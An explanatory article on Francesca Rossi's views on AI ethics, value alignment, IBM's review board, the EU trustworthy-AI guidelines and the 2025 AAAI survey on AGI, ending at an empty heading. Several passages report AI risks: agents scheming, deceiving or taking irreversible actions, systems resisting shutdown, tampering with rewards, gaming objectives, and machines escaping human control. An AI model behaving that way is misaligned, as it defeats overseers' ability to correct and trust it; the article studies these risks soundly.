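# Francesca Rossi's views on AI risk, AGI and governance since 2015

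## From the 2015 open letter to research on value alignment

Francesca Rossi (born 1962) is an Italian computer scientist who leads AI ethics at IBM. She studied at the University of Pisa and became a full professor at the University of Padua. Her early research dealt with constraints, where a program looks for solutions that satisfy a given set of rules, and with preferences, where a program must store and combine what people want. She spent 2014–15 at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute among fellows from the sciences and the humanities, and in 2015 she joined IBM's T.J. Watson research centre in New York. In an IBM profile, *Francesca Rossi*, she credits the Radcliffe year with turning her towards ethical questions in AI. In 2022 she became president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a worldwide scientific society.

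Four terms recur in the debate Rossi entered. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. One can care about value alignment without believing in AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. For example, a film recommender that steers a child towards violent films has an alignment problem, though it is nowhere near AGI. Much of what Rossi has said since 2015 depends on separating value alignment from the other three ideas.

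### The letters of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It followed this with an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter is short and mild. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and stated the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They expected AI's impact on society to grow, but in the letter they did not mention extinction or superintelligence, give a date for human-level AI, or ask anyone to slow down or governments to regulate.

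Rossi was the fifth person to sign the letter, according to *AI Magazine*'s 2015 reprint, which lists the first signatories in the order they signed. It lists her as a professor at "Padova & Harvard", president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and co-chair of AAAI's committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues. So she held a role in AI ethics before she worked for IBM.

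By signing, Rossi committed herself to little more than the view that this research was worth doing. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also signed, though they have never agreed about superintelligence.

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the research agenda attached to the letter, goes further than the letter itself. Half of it covers short-term problems such as jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and software verification. The other half covers systems that might "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks", including machines that resist being switched off, machines that tamper with their own reward signals, and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained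 self-improvement. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as home insurance makes sense without a belief that the house will burn down. They also quoted an earlier AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. A footnote names Rossi among 17 people who gave feedback, so she knew the long-term half of the agenda, but it doesn't show how great she thought the danger was.

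The letter she signed that July called instead for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as quoted in *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Researchers presented the letter in Buenos Aires at the conference of IJCAI, the organisation Rossi then led, and the signatory list kept by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) includes her. Her signature is relevant to her later opposition to the 2023 pause letter because it shows that she had been willing to ask for a prohibition on a particular use of AI.

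After the January letter, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million. The first round of FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, including Rossi. *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016) gives the recommended amount for her project, "Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems", as $275,000, well above the average for the round. In FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Rossi called the programme "much needed" because it combined safety with interdisciplinary work, which other international funders did not do.

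### The Asilomar interview

Two years later FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI that Rossi also signed. Asked why in *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017), she said that people from many disciplines had turned out to agree on a large set of principles that nobody had yet written down. She worded her endorsement carefully, speaking of signing "at least the principles that basically everybody unanimously agreed on".

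Rossi told Conn that value alignment was the principle "closest to my heart". The principle as written covers "highly autonomous" systems, but Rossi argued that it should equally cover systems that advise a person who makes the final decision, because a doctor who works with a machine needs to know that its values fit the doctor's own. Conn then relayed the computer scientist Toby Walsh's remark that people discussed alignment as a problem for the age of superintelligence when it was already a problem. Rossi agreed completely. She said it needed solving "right now" for the systems already working with doctors and other professionals, and "not because we think that there will be some sort of superintelligence".

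In that sentence, Rossi rejected superintelligence as the reason for the work but took no position on whether it would ever arrive.

Her comment on principle 19, "Capability Caution", is more revealing. The principle is that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts have reached no consensus. It opens the "Longer-Term Issues" section of the legislative resolution that LegiScan reproduces. Rossi replied by describing what she would like to see built. She was "for building AI systems that augment human intelligence instead of replacing human intelligence", and she saw no upper limit on AI "in that respect".

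Because of those last three words, her view is compatible with the principle but does not imply it. The principle applies to an AI system that outperforms people with no person involved, a case her answer does not address. Most arguments for existential risk start from unlimited growth in what machines can do alone, while unlimited growth in what people and machines do together is an optimistic forecast. IBM's own principles also gave augmentation as the purpose of AI, so her answer may partly reflect her employer's position, though her research had centred on joint decisions by people and machines since the FLI grant proposal.

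### Ethics as a kind of preference

Rossi told Conn that "for every job, for every task, we need to write down the values" and then find out how to embed them in the system. By then she had a proposal for doing this, which came from the FLI grant. She wrote it with the psychologist Joshua Greene, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas and the computer scientists Kristen Brent Venable and Brian Williams.

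In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) considered decisions that several people and machines make together. A voting rule that combines their preferences will select an unethical option if enough of them prefer it. They proposed replacing plain voting with a "fusion" of preferences, moral values and safety constraints. Some constraints would be hard, meaning no outcome may violate them, and others would be soft, meaning a good enough overall result could override them. Where the consequences of an action are uncertain, the system would cap the probability of violating a hard constraint.

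Greene and colleagues acknowledged that all three approaches are hard to implement. A rule such as "don't kill" does not specify machine movements, so the machine has to recognise which movements would amount to killing in a given situation. Calculating the best consequences requires a representation of all the available actions, and imitating a virtuous character requires a grasp of what matters in the case at hand. Fully implemented, all three seem to need "something like general intelligence". Rules can also produce an outcome no one can accept, or fail to cover a case their makers did not foresee. Aristotle's answer was a judge with the good sense to correct the law. Greene and colleagues had no machine equivalent and offered only a hybrid, which would start from simple rules and rough cost-benefit estimates and learn when to trust each. The paper was a research proposal and included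 no experiment. AAAI gave it a Blue Sky award, its prize for promising new directions.

In *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018), Rossi and Nicholas Mattei, then her colleague at IBM, moved from proposal to methods. They started with a list of systems that had met their stated goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points instead of racing. A sorting program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Their remedy was to leave the system free to find its own path to the goal within a boundary.

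They described two ways to set a boundary. In the first, the system learns the boundary from examples. A parent marks some films as suitable for a child and others as not, and the recommender learns one policy from those marks and another from the child's ratings. A single adjustable parameter sets how much weight each policy has. In the second, someone writes the boundary as rules, in the same notation as the user's preferences, and the system measures how far the preferences are from the rules. This second approach draws directly on Rossi's earlier field.

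### Measuring the distance between a wish and a principle

The notation is the conditional preference network, or CP-net, a set of rules of the form "if this holds, I prefer A to B, other things being equal". *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018), by Andrea Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable, gives a way to measure the distance between two CP-nets. An invented example shows how this works, using a rule that Greene and colleagues gave as an illustration, to prefer driving slowly on a country road.

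A driver has to choose a road and a speed. The driver's preferences and the ethical principle both favour the country road, which is shorter and burns less fuel, but they differ on speed.

| Choice | Driver's preferences | Ethical principle |
|---|---|---|
| Road | country over motorway | country over motorway |
| Speed on the country road | fast over slow | slow over fast |
| Speed on the motorway | fast over slow | fast over slow |

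Four trips are possible. Going through the features in order, road before speed, gives two rankings:

- Driver: country-fast, country-slow, motorway-fast, motorway-slow.
- Principle: country-slow, country-fast, motorway-fast, motorway-slow.

Four trips make six pairs, and the rankings put one of them in opposite order, so the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17, on a scale from 0 (identical networks) to 1 (opposite networks).

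With many features, the rankings are too long to write out, so Loreggia and colleagues derived a formula that uses only the rules. With *m* two-valued features, each rule that differs adds 2^(*f* + *m* − 1 − *k*) reversed pairs, where *f* is the number of features that come later in the order and *k* is the number of features the rule depends on. Here *m* is 2. Nothing comes after speed, so *f* is 0, and speed depends on the road, so *k* is 1. The differing rule therefore adds 2^0 = 1 reversed pair. The largest possible total is 2^(*m* − 1) times the sum of 2^*f* over all features, here 2 × (2 + 1) = 6.

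This is an approximation, and it is too low. The driver's rules don't determine whether a slow drive on a country road ranks above a fast one on a motorway, but the approximation ranks the pair anyway by considering road before speed. The exact measure instead adds a penalty, set at half a point in the experiments, when one network ranks a pair and the other does not. That gives 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25.

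In the procedure that Rossi and Mattei describe, the designer then sets a limit on the distance between the networks. If the limit is 0.2, the driver is close enough to the principle, and the system accepts the driver's favourite, speeding on the country road. If the limit is 0.1, the system goes down the driver's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise. What counts as acceptable depends on a second limit, on the distance between individual decisions. If a trip must be the principle's first choice, the system rejects the speeding trip and settles on driving slowly on the country road, the driver's second choice. If one place below the principle's first choice is good enough, the system accepts the speeding trip after all. The mathematics does not determine where to set either limit.

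The method has a more serious problem with another driver, who agrees with the principle about speed on both roads but prefers the motorway. That single difference reverses four of the six pairs. The distance is 0.67, four times the speeder's, and the exact measure gives the same figure. With a limit of 0.5, the system would query the motorway driver and let the speeder proceed. Loreggia and colleagues note that a difference in the first feature alone always puts the distance at one half or more. Because the method only counts reversed pairs, it treats a reversal that wastes some petrol the same as one that may kill a pedestrian.

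In slides for a 2016 talk at MIRI, Rossi had favoured a stricter approach, which gave the moral ordering priority and used preferences only when they were consistent with it. The 2018 thresholds allow more flexibility but tolerate some violations by design.

The formula also assumes that features take two values, that preferences never run in a circle, and that both networks share an order of features in which no feature depends on a later one. Loreggia and colleagues offered a variant without the shared order, since people may structure the same choice differently. For two networks with nine features, computing the exact distance took about 33 seconds, while the approximation took 27 milliseconds. But when used to judge which of two networks was nearer to a third, the approximation was wrong about 9% of the time. They ran these tests on randomly generated networks because they lacked real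 data, so the error rates don't measure how well the approximation compares people's moral preferences.

In *Preferences and ethical principles in decision making*, the same four researchers found that following the ethical ordering did not significantly worsen decisions by the user's own standards. In *CPMETRIC* (2018), Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the distance. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2025), which Rossi co-wrote with Awad, Levine and others, examines when people think it acceptable to jump a queue. Its preference-based model predicted those judgments better than standard machine-learning methods did.

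This work does not settle who writes the ethical network, a question Rossi and Mattei raised themselves, along with what to do when cultures disagree or when values change after a system is in use. They also acknowledged that CP-nets can express only some kinds of rule. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had raised a deeper objection for very capable systems in the agenda on which Rossi gave feedback in 2015. They warned that spelling out human preferences explicitly "may not be practical" once a system acts powerfully across many domains, and they pointed to methods by which machines might learn values instead. Rossi has since told the writer Calum Chace that she hopes progress on present-day problems will teach lessons for aligning very advanced AI, including superintelligence. She may be right, but the CP-net experiments do not test this, because they cover choices with at most nine features,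 all listed in advance.

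## Trustworthy AI at IBM and in the European guidelines

Rossi and Mattei had not said who should write a machine's ethical rules. For IBM's own products, this task went to an internal ethics board that Rossi co-chairs. When she joined IBM in 2015, she gathered 40 colleagues to study AI ethics. *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021) traces the board to a paper by this group, in which IBM promised to create one. IBM's five-year review of the board (IBM, 2024) gives 2019 as its founding year. The board's aim was "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that meets stated requirements such as fairness, transparency, robustness and human oversight.

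The board works from three principles that IBM announced in 2018: the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, data and insights belong to their creators, and new technology must be transparent and explainable. Under the data principle, IBM uses a client's data only with the client's agreement and for purposes the contract describes. The transparency principle requires IBM to disclose when it uses AI, where the main data came from and how it trained the system.

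The data principle protects fewer people than its wording suggests, because the "creator" is IBM's client. A bank, for example, keeps the rights to its loan records, but the principle doesn't protect the borrowers those records describe.

### From proposal to decision

Principles this general don't tell programmers what to do in their daily work. Rossi made much the same point in Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), an interview with Anja Kaspersen. One of the board's first jobs was to write a glossary, because IBM staff around the world were using the same words for different things. The board was at first mostly a place for discussion, but IBM later restructured it to give it more power to make decisions.

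Suppose an IBM team wants to sell a bank a system that recommends which loan applications to accept. Under IBM's process, the team first takes its plan to a "focal point", an employee who represents the board in that business unit. According to Reed (2024), in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, the focal point considers who will use the system, whether it could cause harm or violate anyone's rights, whether it complies with privacy law and industry rules, and what the board decided in earlier cases. The focal point can approve a low-risk project alone. A lending system affects people's access to money, so it would probably need a formal risk assessment and go to the board.

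The developers can test the model with software that IBM has released for anyone to use. One toolkit, AI Fairness 360, contains 70 measures of fairness and ten algorithms for reducing bias. The measures can give different results. Suppose the test data cover 100 men and 100 women, 60 of the men and 42 of the women repaid their loans, and the model approves exactly those people. Comparing approval rates gives 42/60, or 0.7, which is a large gap. Comparing only the people who repaid shows no gap, because the model approved all of them. The software can calculate both figures, but someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters in lending.

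Rossi told Carnegie Council that bias testing "cannot be just completely automated". A model with no field for race or gender may still use another variable that stands in for one, and people have to think about whether it does.

The board can then approve the system, approve it with restrictions in the contract (for example, that a loan officer must make the final decision), or refuse it. Rossi said the board could refuse a system because of the technology, the use, or a client whose values don't match IBM's. Board members are all IBM employees, senior enough to carry out the decision in their own divisions, and the board answers to a committee of IBM's most senior leaders. Rossi said IBM chose not to have an external advisory board because it preferred to work with many outside organisations rather than a few fixed advisers. That may bring in more opinions, but it gives no outsider a vote.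 In its five-year review, IBM described the process at length but did not report how many projects the board had changed or refused.

The board has refused at least one client request that is publicly known. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board declined, concluding that manual checks would be sufficient and less intrusive, since nobody would keep the photos for an AI database. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report published by Euronews, attributes this account to Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer and Rossi's co-chair at the time. The board can therefore turn down a sale, but the only account of this refusal comes from IBM and omits the client's name and what Rossi argued.

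In June 2020 IBM went further and told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition (Meyer 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). It later signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that includes facial recognition for police and immigration officers, according to Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The platform compares a face with a whole database, the type of system IBM had called the most likely to be used for mass surveillance. An IBM spokesman, whom the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, denied any conflict, saying the platform "is not used in mass surveillance". That defence depends on a narrow reading of the 2020 commitments. Rossi's description of the process implies that a contract this sensitive should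 have gone to the board, which makes it a harder test of the board than the fever cameras.

### Why Rossi avoids the phrase "ethical AI"

Rossi dislikes the phrase "ethical AI". "Technology is not ethical or unethical, it's the whole ecosystem around it," she told Baram (2021) for the *Fortune* profile *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*. By the ecosystem she meant researchers, developers, policymakers, consumers and others. This explains why IBM built a review process as well as software, and why, as she told Carnegie Council, it has no "AI ethics team" that everyone else can leave the problem to.

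She also told Baram that companies should go beyond the law, because selling a lawful product that would damage clients' trust is bad for the company. This is a good argument when the client would object to the product, but it is weaker when the client wants the product and the harm falls on somebody else, as with the fever cameras, which the client had requested and the board thought too intrusive. In the Carnegie Council interview, Rossi described trust as a means to a future in which AI supports human values, and said people need good reasons to trust.

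Rossi told Kaspersen that AI ethics must also include her earlier research on putting values into machines, and that neither data nor rules would be enough alone. Data can miss a rule so obvious that nobody wrote it down, and rules have gaps, which had led her and her co-authors to propose a hybrid of the two in 2016.

### The European guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people, Rossi among them, to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements:

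- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines were voluntary. Rossi's clearest contribution to them came from a paper she had co-written for a project called AI4People, outside the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted five principles from the paper: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, and operate transparently.

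The draft also had a section on "critical concerns", on which the group had not reached consensus. The law firm Faegre Drinker listed them: identifying people without consent, AI that is not disclosed as AI, scoring citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and longer-term concerns such as artificial consciousness and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

By April the long-term section had gone, and so had any mention of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta reconstructed both deletions from interviews with members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, were asked to draw up the red lines. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and covert AI. Metzinger said that industry members pressed the group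 to drop the term. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC singled out the head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment. Companies, including IBM, supplied 23 of the 52 members, and only four members were experts in ethics.

Industry pressure may explain the loss of the red lines, but the section on long-term risks was removed because two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed. A footnote still recorded that some members counted superintelligence and artificial consciousness among long-term risks and that "many others consider this unrealistic". Metzinger thought such scenarios very unlikely, but he didn't think that was a reason to ignore them. His argument resembles the case for insurance that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had made in 2015.

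Klöver and Fanta do not mention Rossi on either side. Dignum and Floridi co-wrote the AI4People paper with her, but that does not show that she shared their objection. By signing the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, she had publicly supported something close to one of Metzinger's red lines. When Kaspersen asked her about the group's work in 2022, Rossi stressed its independence from the Commission and its mix of disciplines, and did not mention either dispute.

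### The charge of ethics washing

*The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019), published the day after the guidelines appeared, quotes Metzinger's claim that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time" and so delays regulation. Metzinger called this "ethics washing". Haggstrom had worked with him on text that the group did not adopt, and shared his disappointment. But Metzinger also called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject".

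He also called the name "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy, in an extract reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Rossi comes close to this position when she avoids the term "ethical AI" because ethics belongs to the people around a machine. If that is so, it is hard to see why trustworthiness should belong to the machine. She could answer that "trustworthy" here just means reliable for good reasons, as it does for a bridge. But people judge a bridge by testing it, whereas several of the seven requirements, especially accountability, describe what organisations do.

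The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2019) defended the guidelines as a hard-won consensus that gave companies and governments practical help. Rossi was less direct when Kaspersen asked whether ethics washing worried her. She described how the field had moved from awareness to principles, then to policies and finally to standards, company procedures and proposed laws. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the principles led nowhere, but it doesn't address Metzinger's complaint about who wrote the guidelines and what they took out.

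The EU AI Act is the better reply. Rossi told Carnegie Council that the Commission had based its 2021 proposal on the group's idea of trustworthy AI and added four levels of risk, with legal obligations attached. The final Act of 2024 included the seven requirements in a recital as non-binding principles and made several of them, including human oversight, transparency and robustness, binding for high-risk systems.

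The Act also restored some of the red lines. It bans social scoring and most real-time facial identification by police in public places, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. It does not cover military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models, and a recital on these models mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent, which the expert group had reduced to a footnote.

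So the guidelines did not prevent regulation. They may have slowed it a little, because Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018, fearing it would finish the guidelines late. Metzinger had wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised", and the Act came much closer to that than voluntary guidelines could.

### Autonomous agents and loss of control

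IBM's review suits harms that someone can foresee from a description of the product, its data, its buyer and its purpose, such as biased lending, leaked records, unexplained decisions and intrusive surveillance. The review's remedies are a contract clause or a refusal, and both depend on people still controlling the system.

Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop a highly capable system. It could begin in training or testing, before there was a client or a use to assess. A usage restriction would not help either, because it binds only the client. The European requirement of human oversight comes closer to addressing the risk, but it only helps while people are still able to oversee the system.

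IBM at first saw little need to plan for this. In its 2017 principles, which SwissCognitive (2017) reprinted, the company predicted that its systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". In *AI agents* (2025), IBM's ethics board defined an agent as software that "has agency to act in its environment", choosing and carrying out actions towards set goals. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because an agent that pursues goals set by people may still lack goals of its own. But software that acts without continuous human oversight is very different from the advisory systems IBM had in mind in 2017.

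Rossi was one of five co-chairs and executive sponsors of the agents paper. It covers risks beyond bias and privacy, including agents that apply learned goals in the wrong situations, take actions nobody can reverse, or develop a capacity for "scheming" and use deception to reach a goal. It recommends giving each agent only the tools it needs, limiting it to the permissions of the person using it, recording its actions, detecting endless loops and keeping people involved. These are sensible precautions against a confused or hijacked agent, but a deceptive one is harder to guard against because a record of its actions doesn't reveal why it took them. The paper does not discuss loss of control or superintelligence.

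Rossi's title at IBM later became Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, and the AI Ethics Board became the Responsible Technology Board. Neither new name includes the word "ethics", which fits Rossi's long-standing dislike of the term "ethical AI".

IBM's current framework does cover agents. Its fairness standard now includes "human value alignment" and applies to systems that are "executing tasks" as well as those that make predictions or recommendations. IBM also expects a robust system to cope with unpredictable behaviour by other AI systems. The framework still does not address loss of control. Rossi and her current co-chair, Betsy Greytok, compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". IBM has a commercial interest in that comparison, since in May 2026 it announced products for both deploying and governing agents at scale (IBM, *Think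 2026*, 2026).

Agents are also hard to reconcile with the principle of augmentation. In IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, the board says that augmenting human intelligence excludes "operating independently of, or replacing it". Yet one success cited in the agents paper is an IBM system that handles 94% of employees' questions to the personnel department. IBM says this frees the staff for more important work. That may be true of that department, but the argument widens "augment" to include doing most of a task without the staff.

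In IBM's *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?*, Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher and board member, gave a reason to concentrate on nearer problems, such as agents that send inappropriate emails or stop machines by mistake. He said of superintelligence, "We're closer, but we're still far away". If superintelligence is that far away, product reviewers can reasonably leave loss of control to others, but they have no way to check whether he is right.

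## The AAAI panel of 2025 and its findings on AGI

Varshney gave one researcher's estimate, but as president of AAAI, Rossi could put similar questions to hundreds of researchers. She chose 24 experienced researchers for a panel on the future of AI research. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, they worked with her on 17 chapters, on topics including reasoning, hardware and geopolitics. They held monthly calls and met in person for one day in January 2025. Another 15 people contributed to particular chapters. AAAI (2025) published the results that March as *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Rossi signed the introduction as president for 2022–2025.

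AAAI also invited its whole community to take a survey, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. 53% were in North America, and about 20% were students.

The panel had a similar slant. Its members and contributors included people from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Three members, Christian Bessiere, Eugene Freuder and Alan Mackworth, are known for work on constraints, Rossi's own early field. So the group knew a great deal about the alternatives to today's leading models but had less direct experience of building those models.

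### Doubts about scaling

Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models. In early 2025, the heads of several AI companies expected AGI soon. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI saw it "coming into view", while many academics thought such talk was marketing.

In its survey, AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". On a related question, 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025).

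Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig and Besmira Nushi joined the panel members for the AGI chapter. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel saw in current systems. The systems planned poorly over long periods, could not keep learning after training, had no structured memory of past episodes, and were weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world. These weaknesses give reason to doubt that a larger version of the same model would be enough for AGI, but less reason to doubt that AGI is near, because engineers might add a memory or a planner without giving up neural networks.

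Around 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until researchers know how to control such systems fully. RTInsights notes that this majority includes people who think a halt unenforceable, not necessarily undesirable. Zazoom Social News' *Rossi Ibm* (2026) reports that Rossi has since called slowing AI development impossible. A larger majority, 82%, wanted AGI systems developed by private companies to be under public control. This radical demand received much less attention than the figure on scaling.

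Finally, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred, according to figures repeated in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The choice is slightly artificial, because most people who pursue AGI would also say they want its benefits to justify its risks. The answer therefore shows the respondents' priorities better than it shows how many oppose AGI.

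### How many people answered

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% does not represent all 475 people. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. The percentages suggest how many people chose two other topics. The results on ethics and safety fit a group of 160 people (76.25%, for example, is 122 out of 160), and those on agents fit a group of 167, each about a third of the sample.

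If 31% to 55% of the 475 respondents answered the AGI questions, that group had about 147 to 261 people, and 76% of it is about 112 to 199 people. If all 475 had answered, 76% would be 361.

Chance is unlikely to explain a majority this big among 147 people, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. But the sample was not random, because people selected themselves twice, first by opening the survey and then by picking AGI from the list of topics. Enthusiasts might have been keener to answer, or people annoyed by the hype might have been, and there is no way to tell which from the result. Mackworth gave the same warning about self-selection in his chapter on embodied AI.

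The respondents also had no common definition of AGI, since the field has none. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* defines it as the ability to learn as well as people do. ELLIS Alicante's *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025) quotes a researcher whose standard was "the same level of competence and complexity as human intelligence". A machine could meet the first standard and fail the second, so respondents who gave the same answer on scaling may have been predicting different things.

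### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

Journalists overstated the finding. Live Science replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, and reported that 76% of all 475 researchers doubted them. It added that most of those polled believed technology companies had reached a "dead end". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* merged the 24 panel members with the survey respondents into "a panel of hundreds". TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* emphasized computing power. The article that ELLIS Alicante reproduced kept the words "current approaches" but implied that everyone had answered.

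These changes matter because the question was about a method. Someone who expected AGI by 2028 from a new kind of system could have answered "very unlikely", and so could someone who thought AGI impossible. Respondents could also doubt that scaling leads to AGI and still think it useful. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), a critique of the AI industry, contrasted the 76% with industry claims that AGI was as little as two years away. That comparison is fair for forecasts based on scaling alone, but AAAI did not ask respondents for a date.

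Stuart Russell, a panel member, went nearly as far as the headlines. He told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". He objected that current systems are large feedforward circuits, which pass information through a fixed series of steps. He argued that such circuits represent some concepts so inefficiently that they have to be enormous, need vast amounts of data and still leave gaps. For example, he said, ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs by finding those gaps.

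### The chapter on ethics and safety

Russell had doubts about scaling but was still concerned about AI. He and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, which treats the loss of human control as a far more serious risk than IBM's framework or the European guidelines do.

Conitzer and Russell reject the idea that "ethics" researchers deal with present harms and "safety" researchers with future ones. They point out that AI can already be unsafe, and that building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. They attribute the split partly to the field's history. After several periods of over-promising and lost funding, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. Others avoided the subject because they suspected companies of talking up extreme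 outcomes to distract from harms they were already causing. Conitzer and Russell doubt that a company gains much by saying its product may end humanity, though they accept that present harms deserve attention. They also note that both groups had long campaigned against autonomous weapons, as Rossi had in 2015.

Conitzer and Russell's argument about control starts from the claim that objectives are hard to state correctly. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and a very capable machine might also pursue an objective that differs from what people want. They add that almost any objective gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, so people might be unable to stop it. They call the resulting danger an "obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than humans, and quote Alan Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

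This claim is stronger than the argument supports. The argument shows why a highly capable system with a badly chosen objective would be dangerous, but how likely anyone is to build one depends on how well alignment methods work. The chairs offer some evidence on that point, describing today's methods as "extremely brittle" and saying that both technical and regulatory safeguards are lacking. One of their open questions is what the early warning signs of AI escaping human control might be.

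The survey respondents' leading concerns were more familiar ones, namely misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%). Most (56%) wanted the people who work on short-term and long-term problems to coordinate better. This supports the chairs' view of the split between those two groups, but it doesn't show that respondents agreed with them about a takeover.

It would also be wrong to attribute the argument to Rossi. She selected the panel, and all its members could comment on every chapter, but she did not chair this one. Her introduction calls for AI "aligned to human values" and reliable in high-stakes uses, and does not mention AGI, extinction or loss of control. AAAI states that the findings are the members' opinions and not those of their employers, so they are not IBM's position either. Rossi did give Russell a prominent place in the most public project of her AAAI presidency.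 In the European group of 2018, by contrast, Virginia Dignum had threatened to leave over a section on long-term risks. She also sat on Rossi's panel and co-chaired its chapter on agents.

### Rossi's own view of AGI

In *Beyond big models*, an IBM article about the survey, Brodsky quotes Rossi, who sided with the majority. She said AI had made huge advances, but to get near AGI "models need to truly understand, not just predict". Her evidence was that some models could solve mathematics problems at Olympiad gold-medal level yet fail at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do.

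The example is good evidence that the models were unreliable. It is weaker evidence that they lacked understanding, because Rossi did not say what a machine would have to do to prove that it understands. Without such a test, any success can be attributed to prediction alone.

She was cautious about AGI itself. "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI," she said, and added that if it implies replacing people, "we believe AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it". Her first point is right, as the survey illustrates. Her second changes the subject from what AI will be able to do to what it should be for, much as her answer on the limits of AI had done in 2017. The "we" suggests that she was speaking for IBM, which has an interest in the answer. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the company backs neuro-symbolic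 AI as a path to AGI. This approach combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or search.

### Thinking fast and slow

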